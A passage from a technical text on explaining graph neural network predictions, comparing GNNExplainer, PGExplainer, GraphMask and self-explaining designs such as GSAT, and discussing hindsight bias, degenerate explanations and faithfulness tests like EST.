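A user who has only the model and the mask can detect some of these failures. If the predicted probability is higher on the explanation than on the full graph, some of the discarded edges must have counted against the prediction, at least in combination. This happens with $\{a, b\}$ in the four-neighbour example, where the probability rises from 0.881 to 0.953. The mask gives these opposing edges the same low weights as irrelevant ones. A second run with the opposite class as the target, or a signed score such as occlusion, can tell them apart.

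Another sign is a mask that changes between restarts. Di Mauro and colleagues saw this with GNNExplainer, and Li and colleagues measured it before they built XGNNCert. Over five runs on the same graphs, the average share of edges that differed between two explanations ranged from 36.8% on SG+House to 76.9% on the molecules. Li and colleagues left GNNExplainer out of their main experiments because of this instability.

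Redundant edges are one cause of disagreement between runs with different random starts. If either of two edges is enough for the prediction, the size penalty lowers their weights until they add up to just enough. Without the entropy penalty, every way of dividing that total between them would give the same loss. The entropy penalty favours keeping one edge and dropping the other, and the random start determines which. In this case the disagreement is informative because it reveals two alternative reasons for the same prediction.

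The penalties can also produce disagreement about edges that have almost no effect on the prediction. He and colleagues show that the entropy penalty has no effect on a weight of exactly one half and pushes any other weight further from it. They conclude that, for edges whose gradient keeps its sign, the penalty only speeds up the optimisation. But the weights start at random values around one half, so for an edge that barely affects the prediction, the penalty amplifies the random difference between its starting weight and one half.

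In a molecule with 30 atoms and 60 directed edges, PyTorch Geometric's default size penalty pushes the weight of an irrelevant edge down with a constant strength of 0.005. The default entropy penalty pushes the weight away from one half with a strength of $M_e/60$, where $M_e$ is the unrestricted number that determines the weight. The entropy penalty is stronger if $M_e$ starts above 0.3. With the default spread of starting values, about one irrelevant edge in eight starts above 0.3, so its weight rises instead of falling, and which edges rise changes from one restart to the next.

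It therefore helps to look at which edges change between runs. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports a related pattern in models that produce their own explanations. When such a model received its own explanation as input, its scores changed mainly for unimportant edges and stayed fairly stable for important ones. If the same few edges score highest in every run of GNNExplainer and only the rest change, those few deserve more trust than the mask as a whole.

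Weights that stay near the middle are a third warning sign. The optimisation may simply have stopped too early, which is common with the default settings and easy to check by running it for longer or at a higher learning rate. The size penalty can also hold a useful edge at an intermediate weight. The worst possibility is that the model responds to half an edge in a way that it never responds to a whole one. Suppose the logit depends on one edge's weight as

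$$z = 1 + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\omega) - 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\omega - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

The logit is 1 with or without the edge, so adding or removing the edge doesn't change the prediction. At an edge weight of one half, however, the logit is 3, and the probability rises from 0.731 to 0.953. Without penalties, GNNExplainer would converge to one half and rate the edge as moderately important. The gradient changes sign between weights of 0 and 1, as it did for almost every edge in the graph classifiers that He and colleagues tested.

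Rounding the weights to 0 or 1 and running the model on the resulting subgraph exposes this problem, because the high confidence disappears. But the subgraph is still not a natural input. In an experiment in *NICE*, edge masking degraded the target prediction by 0.57 on a normalised scale when the explanation was the known correct one, and by 0.59 when it was random. Using noise instead of masking reduced these figures to 0.02 and 0.04. If a prediction collapses on the masked graph, the cause may therefore be the unfamiliar input more than a bad choice of edges.

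## Training one explainer for many predictions

GNNExplainer fits a new mask for every prediction. In timings by Luo and colleagues, this took about 650 milliseconds per node of the BA-Shapes graph, so a million predictions would take seven and a half days. Because it fits each mask separately, nothing forces similar edges to get similar weights, and a mask can give high weights to whichever edges most easily reproduce that one prediction.

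The alternative is to train a small neural network on many predictions at once. The network takes a description of an edge and returns its weight, and after training it can explain a new prediction without any optimisation. PGExplainer and GraphMask, both published in 2020, work this way.

### PGExplainer

PGExplainer describes an edge by the vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ that its two nodes have after the GNN's last layer. It joins them end to end and feeds them to a small network with parameters $\Psi$:

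$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}_\Psi([z_i ; z_j]), \qquad \theta_{ij} = \sigma(\omega_{ij})$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation. PGExplainer treats the edges as independent once it has computed these probabilities. To explain a prediction about a node $v$, it also includes $z_v$ in the input, so the same edge can get different scores for different nodes.

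PGExplainer always gives the same score to two edges whose nodes have identical vectors. If a molecule has two NO₂ groups in equivalent positions, the explainer must therefore keep both or drop both, whereas GNNExplainer can keep just one. Keeping both shows the reader that there are two groups but hides that one might have been enough.

### Sampling edges with the binary concrete distribution

PGExplainer learns by sampling random subgraphs, where GNNExplainer substitutes a single average graph. Ordinary coin tosses would not work here, because an edge that is either present or absent gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Luo and colleagues replace the toss with a sample from the binary concrete distribution. They draw a number $\epsilon$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute the edge's weight as

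$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

All the randomness is in $\epsilon$, so for a given draw the weight is a smooth function of $\omega_{ij}$, with slope $\hat{e}_{ij}(1-\hat{e}_{ij})/\tau$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights come to 0 or 1. For an edge with $\omega = 1$, and so $\theta = 0.731$, three draws give these weights:

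| Draw $\epsilon$ | $\tau = 5$ | $\tau = 2$ | $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.440 | 0.355 | 0.000006 |
| 0.3 | 0.508 | 0.519 | 0.822 |
| 0.8 | 0.617 | 0.767 | 1.000 |

At any temperature $\tau$, the weight exceeds one half whenever $\epsilon$ exceeds $1 - \theta = 0.269$, which happens with probability $\theta$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 in those cases and 0 otherwise. *NAEx* (2025), which applies the same design to models that match nodes across two networks, also notes that a low temperature makes the mask closer to binary.

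A low temperature also reduces the slope nearly to zero. For the draw of 0.1, it falls from 0.114 at $\tau = 2$ to 0.00006 at $\tau = 0.1$. Luo and colleagues therefore lower the temperature only from 5 to 2 during training. At $\tau = 2$, 80% of the weights sampled for this edge lie between 0.355 and 0.832. The GNN therefore mostly receives partial edges, which carry the same risk of misleading scores as in GNNExplainer.

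The loss adds up the cross-entropies over all training predictions $i$, sampled subgraphs $k$ and classes $c$:

$$L(\Psi) = -\sum_i \sum_k \sum_c P_\Phi(c \mid G_i)\, \log P_\Phi\big(c \mid \hat{G}_i^{(k)}\big) + \text{penalties}$$

The target is the GNN's original probability for each class. The penalties are again on size and entropy, with strengths of 0.05 and 1.0. The size penalty has to act on the edge weights to shrink the explanation. The paper describes it as acting on $\omega$, but that would push every probability toward one half.

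Training takes 30 passes through the chosen predictions. To explain a new prediction, the user runs the GNN once to get the node vectors, runs the small network on each edge and ranks the edges by score.

### How accurate PGExplainer is

The 2020 paper reported a higher AUC than GNNExplainer on all six of its datasets. An extended version, Luo, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, repeats those results and adds a test on an ordinary GCN:

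| Dataset | GNNExplainer, original GNN | PGExplainer, original GNN | GNNExplainer, GCN | PGExplainer, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.925 | 0.963 | 0.742 | 0.999 |
| BA-Community | 0.836 | 0.945 | 0.708 | 0.825 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 | 0.987 | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.875 | 0.907 | 0.714 | 0.683 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.742 | 0.926 | 0.498 | 0.566 |
| MUTAG (4,337 molecules) | 0.727 | 0.873 | 0.587 | 0.843 |

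The "original GNN" is the design from the GNNExplainer experiments. With a GCN, PGExplainer still scores highest on five datasets, but its lead on BA-2Motifs means little because its AUC there is close to chance. The GCN classifies 95% of the BA-2Motifs test graphs correctly, so an accurate classifier does not guarantee that PGExplainer will find the planted motif.

PGExplainer's speed advantage is clearer. Once trained, it took 6 to 80 milliseconds to explain each prediction with the original GNN, 12 to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer. These figures exclude training, which took 4.6 to 43 seconds. With that training time counted once, PGExplainer becomes faster overall after explaining eight predictions on BA-Shapes and 107 on the molecules.

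In later tests, the large accuracy gains reported for PGExplainer in 2020 depended on the GNN and the dataset. In *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks*, Guerra, Spinelli and colleagues (2022) ran the original code with the original settings on a GIN. They got an AUC of 0.99 on BA-2Motifs, better than the original paper's result, but only 0.63 on the molecules, with a standard deviation of 0.18. In *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026), PGExplainer and GNNExplainer scored almost the same on MUTAG, with fidelity of 0.234 and 0.218 at the smallest explanation size limit and 0.331 and 0.322 at the largest.

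Luo and colleagues also claimed that sharing one network gives a global view of the GNN. The NeurIPS reviewers who accepted their paper asked them not to call the results "global explanations". The objection is fair, because PGExplainer still scores the edges of one graph at a time. Someone who wants to know what the GNN does in general has to compare many of these explanations.

### GraphMask

PGExplainer gives an edge one weight for all layers. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, wanted to know in which layer a model uses an edge. Their method, GraphMask, has a gate $z$ for every message in every layer. An open gate lets the message through, and a closed one replaces it with a vector $b^{(k)}$ that GraphMask learns for layer $k$:

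$$\tilde{m}_{uv}^{(k)} = z_{uv}^{(k)}\, m_{uv}^{(k)} + \big(1 - z_{uv}^{(k)}\big)\, b^{(k)}$$

The replacement matters because setting a message to zero can change the prediction even when the message carries no evidence either way. Suppose every message in the four-neighbour example were larger by 5, and the network subtracted 20 from their sum. The messages would be 7, 6, 4 and 5, and the logit would still be 2. Setting the message from $d$, which carries no evidence, to zero would lower the logit to −3 and flip the class. Replacing it with 5 would leave the logit at 2.

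A closed gate therefore means that a constant could replace the message, but the edge may still matter. For example, if a network only counts neighbours and every message is 1, GraphMask can learn a replacement of 1 and close every gate without changing the output, but deleting any of those edges would change the count.

The weights must also be able to reach exactly 0, because Schlichtkrull and colleagues note that any other value can leak information. A binary concrete sample $s$ never gets there. GraphMask therefore stretches it to a slightly wider range, from $l < 0$ to $r > 1$, and cuts off whatever falls outside 0 and 1:

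$$z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; s\,(r - l) + l)\big)$$

The printed formula has $l$ and $r$ the wrong way round. With the paper's temperature of 1/3 and a range from −0.1 to 1.1, the three draws in the table above give gates of 0, 0.635 and 1. An edge's score is the probability that its gate is not zero, which is 0.858 here. In the experiments, almost all scores ended up close to 0 or 1.

Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the output close to the original:

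$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \min_{\pi,\, b}\ \sum_{G} \Big( \sum_{k} \sum_{(u,v)} \mathbf{1}\big[z_{uv}^{(k)} \neq 0\big] + \lambda\, \big( D[f(G)\,\|\,f(G_S)] - \beta \big) \Big)$$

The first part counts the open gates. $D$ measures how far the output on the gated graph $G_S$ differs from the original, and $\beta$ is the tolerance, which was 0.03 in all experiments. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while $D$ exceeds $\beta$ and falls once $D$ is within the tolerance. The user chooses an acceptable change in the output instead of guessing at the strength of a size penalty. Because all graphs share one $\lambda$, the tolerance applies to the average change, and a single prediction can change by more.

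The symbol $\pi$ stands for the parameters of the small network that sets the gates. This network takes as input the message and the two nodes' vectors from before the layer. It has no access to later layers or to the final prediction.

### Hindsight in per-prediction masks

An explainer that fits a mask to one prediction is given the output it has to reproduce, so it can search for the smallest set of edges that produces it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias. To test for it, they built star-shaped graphs in which 6 to 12 coloured edges lead to a central node. Given a query of two colours, a one-layer GNN predicts whether the first has more edges than the second. The GNN was right every time, which requires counting both colours, so the correct explanation contains every edge of those two colours.

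| Method | Correct share of returned edges | Share of correct edges found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0% | 16.7% | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0% | 16.8% | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, separate gates for each prediction | 96.7% | 26.2% | 41.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, shared gates | 98.8% | 100.0% | 99.4 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two shares. Erasure search looks for the largest set of edges that can be removed without changing the prediction. When the first colour has more edges, it keeps a single edge of that colour, which is enough to produce the same prediction. Otherwise, it keeps no edges, because the GNN makes the same prediction for an empty graph. GNNExplainer finds the same shortcut. However, a single edge is a poor explanation of a model that compares two counts.

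This shortcut isn't possible with shared gates. The network that sets them gets the same input for every edge of a colour, so it has to keep all of that colour's edges or none. Its input also doesn't show which colour has more edges. If it dropped the second colour, the GNN would give the wrong answer whenever that colour had more edges. Keeping both colours is the only choice that works for the whole training set. The two versions of GraphMask differ only in whether the gates are shared, so comparing them isolates the effect of sharing.

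Integrated Gradients also did well, without any training. Its main problem was that its scores varied with the number of edges, so no single cut-off suited every graph. Sharing one explainer across predictions is therefore not the only remedy for hindsight.

PGExplainer has only part of this protection, because the final node vectors can contain the answer. In the network that compares red and blue neighbours, the centre's final vector contains the result of the comparison, so PGExplainer could keep only neighbours of the winning colour. It would still have to treat all of those neighbours alike.

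### What GraphMask found in two language models

The two real models that Schlichtkrull and colleagues studied use graphs built from text. The first answers questions from a set of documents. Its nodes are mentions of people, places and other entities. Three types of edge join mentions that have the same wording, appear in the same document or refer to the same thing, and a fourth type joins all remaining pairs. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges across three layers, and accuracy fell only from 59.0% to 58.6%. Dropping a random quarter of the kept edges lowered accuracy to 55.2%.

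Removing all the edges of one layer at a time provides an independent check of where the model uses them:

| | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without this layer's edges | 33.1% | 41.6% | 52.0% |
| Share of GNNExplainer's total score | 4.3% | 11.9% | 83.8% |
| Share of Integrated Gradients' total score | 11.3% | 33.0% | 55.7% |
| Share of GraphMask's total score | 51.6% | 28.8% | 19.6% |

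The first layer matters most, and only GraphMask gives it the largest share. GNNExplainer mostly kept third-layer edges that pointed to the predicted answer, which is another case of hindsight bias. Integrated Gradients scores the first layer too low because, while the edge weights rise together from zero, a signal from that layer has to pass through two more layers of partial edges.

The kind of removal also matters. Accuracy was 45.2% when all the kept edges were removed from every layer, but 33.1% when only the first layer was removed. This is probably because GraphMask's learned vectors replaced the missing messages in one experiment but not in the other.

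GraphMask also found that this model uses some edges between mentions of the same thing, which an earlier test had suggested were of little use. Only 2.3% of the such edges GraphMask kept joined mentions with the same wording, compared with 32.4% in the whole dataset, so the model apparently relies on these edges when the wording does not match.

The second model does semantic role labelling, which means working out who did what to whom in a sentence. Its graph is the sentence's grammatical structure. In the version that combines a GNN with a network that reads the words in order, GraphMask kept 4% of the messages and the F1 score fell by 0.62 points. In a version with only the GNN, it kept 16% and the score fell by 0.79 points. Both versions already had a built-in gate on every message, but these gates rescale messages and do not show which ones matter. Dropping the 42% of messages with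 the lowest gates lowered the score by 16.1 points.

GraphMask does much worse in a recent benchmark by Nerini and colleagues, who measured how often removing an explainer's top edges hurt the output more than removing random ones. This happened in 31% to 48% of comparisons for GraphMask, depending on the task, and in 84% to 100% for Integrated Gradients. Ties counted as failures, so a figure below 50% doesn't necessarily mean worse than random, but Nerini and colleagues still advise against using GraphMask.

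But their results may not apply to shared gates. GraphMask took 3.36 seconds per explanation in node classification, compared with 0.87 for GNNExplainer, and its scores changed when they ran it again on the same input. Once trained, shared gates would need only a quick pass and would return the same scores each time. So they probably trained new gates for each prediction, which is the version that failed the colour test.

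### Choosing an explainer and recognising a failed one

For a handful of predictions, learning a separate mask for each is simpler and avoids training an explainer. A shared explainer makes sense for thousands of similar predictions, or when the aim is to compare explanations across graphs. *Machines and Mathematical Mutations* (2024), which studies how GNNs classify a kind of directed graph from algebra, uses PGExplainer for both reasons.

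A shared explainer is poorly suited to unusual predictions. If a GNN classifies five molecules in a thousand as toxic because of a rare chemical group, those five contribute only about 0.5% of the terms in the explainer's training loss, so the loss can be low even if their explanations are bad. A separate mask for one of these molecules is optimized for that prediction alone.

A shared explainer can also fail completely, for example by giving almost every edge the same score. If PGExplainer could not tell the edges in the four-neighbour example apart from their node vectors, it would have to give all four the same weight $w$, producing a logit of $2w$. With the size penalty of 0.05 and no entropy penalty, the loss is lowest at $w = 0.635$. The probability of the positive class would still be 0.781, so the predicted class would not change, but the explanation would not show which edges matter.

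The common score can also be close to zero. Guerra and colleagues adapted PGExplainer to GNNs that process many subgraphs of the input, and one variant kept about 0% of the edges in the molecules, with an AUC of 0.58. But the share of edges kept is not enough to judge an explainer. Another variant kept 68% and had an AUC of 0.90, because it ranked the edges well even though its cut-off was poor. They also warn that the explainer fails if the GNN relies only on node features, since no edge then deserves a high score.

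A user can detect a collapse by plotting the scores within several graphs and checking whether they spread out. A stricter test compares the explanation with a mask that gives every edge the explanation's average weight. If both masks keep the GNN's output equally close to the original, the ranking of edges did not help preserve it.

Checking whether a shared explainer is consistent requires retraining it from different random starts, because a trained copy returns the same scores every time. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) compared the six top-ranked edges over five runs, using a distance that is larger when the runs disagree more. PGExplainer's distance was 1.38 on Tree-Grid and 3.42 on the molecules, compared with 4.39 and 4.78 for GNNExplainer. A shared explainer such as PGExplainer can therefore give noticeably different answers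 for molecules after retraining.

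## Models trained to select their own explanatory subgraph

All the explainers so far take a finished model and look for what its prediction depends on. In a self-explaining GNN, producing the explanation is a step in computing the prediction. The model has two parts, trained together. An extractor $e$ reads the whole graph and returns a subgraph, and a classifier $g$ receives only that subgraph and predicts the class:

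$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

These models are attractive because their explanations should be faithful by construction. The classifier cannot use an edge it never receives, so the selected subgraph ought to contain everything the prediction is based on.

### GSAT: noise as a way to select edges

*Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) introduced Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), which selects edges by adding noise to the others. As in PGExplainer, a small network takes the vectors that a GNN computes for an edge's two nodes and outputs a probability $p_e$, and during training a smoothed coin toss keeps or drops each edge. The same GNN, with a different last layer, then classifies the thinned graph.

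The aim is a subgraph $G_S$ that carries much information about the label $Y$ and little about the rest of the input:

$$\max_{G_S}\ I(G_S; Y) \qquad \text{with } I(G_S; G) \le \gamma$$

This is an information bottleneck. Neither term can be computed directly, so Miao and colleagues replace both with bounds. The first becomes the ordinary cross-entropy with the true label. The second becomes a penalty that compares each edge's probability with a fixed number $r$, which they usually set to 0.7:

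$$L = -\log P_\theta(Y \mid G_S) + \beta \sum_{e} \left[ p_e \log\frac{p_e}{r} + (1-p_e)\log\frac{1-p_e}{1-r} \right]$$

The penalty is zero at $p_e = r$ and grows in both directions. With $r = 0.7$, it is 0.357 for an edge that is always present and 1.204 for one that is always absent. GSAT therefore leaves the probabilities of irrelevant edges at 0.7, whereas a size penalty pushes them toward zero.

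To see the effect in the four-neighbour example, keep its messages fixed and choose the four probabilities that minimise this loss for that one graph, with $\beta = 0.1$:

| Edge | Message | Best probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | +2 | 0.995 |
| b | +1 | 0.90 |
| c | −1 | 0.48 |
| d | 0 | 0.70 |

Edges that support the class end up above $r$, the irrelevant edge stays at $r$, and the edge that counts against the class falls below $r$. GNNExplainer's mask with a size penalty could not separate $c$ from $d$. However, the scores are easy to misread, because only probabilities near 1 mark an edge as important, and a cut-off of 0.5 would include $d$ in the explanation.

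GSAT's penalty doesn't favor any particular size, so its explanations can vary widely in size or consist of several separate pieces. Miao and colleagues compared GSAT with explainers applied after training, measuring how well each ranked the edges of the known answer. In one of their datasets, Spurious-Motif, a small motif determines the class, but in the training data the rest of the graph also matches the class 90% of the time.

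| AUC | BA-2Motifs | Mutagenic molecules | Spurious-Motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.674 | 0.620 | 0.589 |
| PGExplainer | 0.846 | 0.609 | 0.723 |
| GraphMask | 0.925 | 0.622 | 0.667 |
| GSAT | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.720 |

GSAT only matched PGExplainer on Spurious-Motif, although a version that started from an already trained GNN reached 0.836. Prediction accuracy on images of digits turned into graphs was 96.2%, compared with 95.7% for the same GNN without GSAT. On Spurious-Motif, GSAT raised accuracy from 38.6% to 44.2% with a GIN but lowered it from 61.4% to 57.0% with a different architecture.

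The noise matters more than the penalty. In a version of Spurious-Motif with a weaker false clue, the AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.660 without the penalty, and to 0.596 without the noise, when GSAT used the probabilities as fixed weights instead of sampling. With the other architecture, removing the noise lowered the AUC much less, from 0.833 to 0.797.

Miao and colleagues also prove that the bottleneck objective can remove spurious correlations. Suppose that every graph contains a subgraph $G_S^*$ that determines the label, that the subgraph can be recovered from the label, and that any noise in the label is independent of the graph. Then $G_S^*$ maximises $I(G_S;Y) - \beta I(G_S;G)$ for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The second assumption is strong. It fails if either of two chemical groups can make a molecule toxic, because knowing that a molecule is toxic is then not enough to tell which group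 it contains.

Even apart from this theorem, GSAT's explanations are only loosely faithful. An edge at $p_e = 0.7$ is outside the explanation, yet the classifier receives it in 70% of the training samples. Designs that cut off everything outside the explanation avoid this problem but share a more serious one.

### How an explanation can encode the answer

The extractor reads the whole graph, so it can work out the answer itself and pass it to the classifier in code. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, illustrate this with graphs of red and blue nodes. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, joined to nothing, which therefore carry no information about the class. Now take this model:

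- The extractor counts the colours. It returns the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise.
- The classifier predicts positive if it receives the violet node and negative if it receives the green one.

This model is always right, and the classifier uses only the explanation. But a reader would conclude from the explanation that a green node made the graph negative, when the actual reason was the number of red and blue nodes, none of which appear in the explanation. A model with the roles of green and violet reversed would be just as accurate, so the same node could explain opposite classes.

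Azzolin and colleagues call such explanations degenerate and prove that they can reach the lowest possible loss. Their theorem assumes that a set of nodes, one per class, occurs in every graph. It also assumes that the label follows a fixed rule, the explanation is never empty, and the extractor is "hard", meaning it gives each node one of only two scores. For GSAT, these scores are 1 for a selected node and $r$ for all others.

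The proof for GSAT computes the loss with the penalty applied to nodes instead of edges. The model above classifies every graph correctly with full confidence, so the cross-entropy is zero. Each node with score $r$ adds nothing to the loss, and the single selected node adds $\beta \log(1/r)$. No non-empty explanation can have a lower loss. With the settings that Azzolin and colleagues used for this task, $r = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the green node adds 0.12. Showing 30 blue nodes instead would add 3.61, so the misleading explanation has a lower loss than the informative one.

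They prove similar results for four other designs, including SMGNN, which directly penalises the size of the explanation. They also extend the result from nodes that occur in every graph to larger subgraphs that occur in only some graphs, provided that each class has its own set of subgraphs and every graph contains at least one from its class's set. The degenerate explanation then has no higher loss than the correct one, as long as it is not larger.

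This is consistent with the theorem of Miao and colleagues, which shows that the right subgraph is *a* best solution, but not that it is the only one. If the label has no noise, the right subgraph determines the label and the label determines the subgraph, so both information terms equal $H(Y)$ and the objective is $(1-\beta)H(Y)$. A node that merely encodes the label gives the same value.

### Degenerate explanations in ordinary training

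Training may not find the lowest-loss solution that the theorem describes, so Azzolin and colleagues trained three designs with their usual losses on the coloured graphs and three real datasets. They adjusted the settings to favour small explanations, but did nothing to make the explanations misleading. The third design, DIR, keeps a fixed share of the nodes, which they set to 1% for the coloured graphs. The table describes the explanations from one training run, except for GSAT on sentences, where it covers all runs. The accuracies are averages over several runs.

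| Design and data | Accuracy | What the explanations highlight |
|---|---|---|
| GSAT, coloured graphs | 100.0% | about one node of the majority colour |
| DIR, coloured graphs | 98.0% | the violet node for one class, about one blue node for the other |
| SMGNN, coloured graphs | 98.9% | the green and violet nodes for one class, nothing for the other |
| SMGNN, digits | 86.8% | background pixels |
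| GSAT, digits | 94.7% | the digit and some background |
| DIR, sentences | 82.5% | commas and full stops for one class, often filler words for the other |
| SMGNN, sentences | 83.0% | emotional words |
| GSAT, sentences | 84.0% | the whole graph |

Degenerate explanations thus sometimes arise by accident, and accuracy does not reveal them. On the coloured graphs, GSAT selects a single red node, which is a subtler problem than selecting a green one. The red node does not show the comparison of two counts, and neither did GNNExplainer's single edge in the colour test of Schlichtkrull and colleagues.

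Someone who controls the training can also deliberately make the model give misleading explanations, including ones that match what people expect to see, usually with little loss of accuracy.

### How well faithfulness scores catch them

Models with planted explanations make a useful test, because a good faithfulness score should reject nearly everything they return. Azzolin and colleagues ran several existing scores on them. As a check for false alarms, they also ran most of the scores on models trained to return all the relevant evidence, which a good score should accept. They could do this only for the coloured graphs and the digits, where they knew what the relevant evidence was. These are the percentages of explanations that each score rejected for GSAT:

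| What the score changes | Bad: colours | Bad: digits | Bad: molecules | Bad: sentences | Sound: colours | Sound: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| removes everything outside the explanation | 12 | 65 | 21 | 51 | 1 | 1 |
| removes the explanation | 15 | 38 | 5 | 19 | – | – |
| removes random edges outside the explanation | 11 | 99 | 70 | 14 | 0 | 15 |
| replaces the rest with that of another graph | 3 | 99 | 99 | 7 | 78 | 35 |
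| EST | 49 | 100 | 94 | 62 | 1 | 5 |

The green node shows why the existing scores fail. Removing everything else leaves no red or blue nodes, so blue is not in the majority and the prediction stays negative. Removing edges does not change the colour counts. Removing the green node leaves the classifier without a clear prediction, so the node appears necessary. The classifier does depend on that node, so tests of necessity do not help here. Replacing the rest of the graph with the rest of another catches many bad explanations of digits and molecules, but it also rejects many sound ones.

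EST, the Extension Sufficiency Test, is the remedy that Azzolin and colleagues propose. It keeps the explanation $R$ and checks every graph between the explanation and the full input:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the change in the output, and $f$ is the whole model, so the extractor runs again on each altered graph. Checking every altered graph would take too long, so EST draws 50 at random, each containing the explanation, about half of the other nodes and about half of the other edges that remain. It takes the largest change, not the average, so that many harmless removals cannot hide one that matters. In the table, it rejects an explanation if any of the 50 graphs changes the predicted class or leaves the model close to undecided.

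The random sampling probably explains why EST misses half the bad explanations on the coloured graphs. In a graph with 60 red and 10 blue nodes, explained by the green node, keeping only the green and blue nodes would flip the prediction. But a random half contains about 30 red and 5 blue nodes, so 50 such samples will almost never include one with a blue majority. Drawing more samples raised the rejection rate to about 65%, while the other scores either did not improve or levelled off at around 17%. Adding the explanation on its own as one more sample would take little extra compute, and EST would then also reject everything that the first score in the table rejects.

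EST has other weak cases:

- **Redundancy.** It tests only whether something is missing. An explanation that contains the real evidence along with irrelevant nodes passes.
- **Whole-graph explanations.** These always pass, because nothing is left to remove. EST rejected none of GSAT's explanations of sentences, all of which covered the whole graph.
- **Unfamiliar graphs.** Half a molecule may change the prediction just because the model has never met anything like it. Azzolin and colleagues accept such false alarms as the price of missing fewer bad explanations.

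The last of these makes the results for ordinary training harder to interpret. On the coloured graphs, EST rejected 59% to 87% of the explanations, depending on the design, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. It also rejected 65% of GSAT's explanations of molecules, but there is no false alarm rate for molecules, so this is much weaker evidence that those explanations are degenerate.

### The smallest subgraph that gives the right class

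An extractor can also leave out essential evidence without using a code. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) assumes a classifier that gives the true label for any graph it receives, which rules out a code that contradicts the task. If accuracy is also perfect and the extractor is hard, the losses of GSAT and several similar designs are lowest exactly when the explanation is the smallest subgraph with the same predicted class as the full graph, which the paper calls a trivial explanation.

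Trivial explanations can be too small to be informative. Suppose one model checks whether a graph has any edge, and another checks whether every node has an edge. Both output yes for a triangle, and for both, any single edge is a trivial explanation. The two models have identical trivial explanations for every graph on which they agree, so no number of these explanations would distinguish them. If a graph has three nodes and only two are joined, the second model outputs no. Any one of the three nodes, taken alone, is an equally good trivial explanation for this output, although a reader would expect to see the isolated node.

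Such an explanation can also have zero faithfulness, as with the toxic molecule that had two harmful groups. If the graph has several edges, removing the one in the explanation does not change the first model's answer.

Trivial explanations work better when the class depends on whether the graph contains a certain motif, as in many molecular tasks. The trivial explanation of a positive prediction then remains sufficient whatever else is added back from the graph, and no smaller part of it has that property. This can fail when the class depends on whether the graph has more red or blue nodes, because adding back nodes of the other colour can reverse the prediction.

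The paper proposes a Dual-Channel GNN, which doesn't have to express every reason as a subgraph. It runs a self-explaining GNN alongside a simple linear model of the summed node features, and a small network learns how to combine them. On the task of comparing red and blue nodes, the combined model relied on the linear part, whose weights show the comparison directly. On a task that required both a cycle and at least two red nodes, it used both parts, and removing either one reduced accuracy from 100% to between 50% and 60%.

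Adding the linear part to SMGNN had mixed results on graphs unlike the training data. On the cycle task with larger graphs or a different kind of base graph, it raised accuracy from 55% to 93% in one test and from 75% to 98% in another. On one test with motifs, it lowered accuracy from 62% to 43%. The linear part also removes one reason to encode counts in a subgraph, but the design doesn't prevent the other part from using a code.

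### Extractors that disagree with themselves

If an explanation contains the evidence that a model used, the model should select the same edges when run on that explanation. The score changes mentioned earlier, which mainly affect unimportant edges, show that it often selects different ones. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* traces these changes to message passing. The extractor scores an edge from the vectors of its two nodes, and those vectors depend on the surrounding edges. On the second run, the first run's scores weaken many of those edges, which changes the node vectors and therefore the scores.

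This does not explain why some scores do not change. The paper's hypothesis is that training gives some edges a stable signal, high or low, from the nodes themselves, while the scores of the remaining edges depend on their surroundings. In an experiment with SMGNN on BA-2Motifs, the scores of irrelevant edges tended to change more where the neighbouring scores changed more. The scores of important edges were mostly stable under a weak size penalty. A very strong penalty made these scores depend on their surroundings too, and accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%. This supports the hypothesis, but a correlation between changes in neighbouring scores cannot show that the proposed signals exist.

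The remedy, Self-Denoising, lowers the score of any edge that changes. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the edge's scores on the two runs, its new score is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\, m_1\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that goes from 0.9 to 0.4 gets a new score of 0.45, while an edge that goes from 0.70 to 0.68 keeps 0.686 and moves ahead of it. The method needs no retraining of the extractor and added only 4% to 6% to the computation. It raised the AUC in all 16 combinations of four designs and four datasets, by up to 3.9 percentage points. Averaging the explanations of five separately trained models, an earlier remedy, costs about 400% more computation, and the two work better together than averaging alone.

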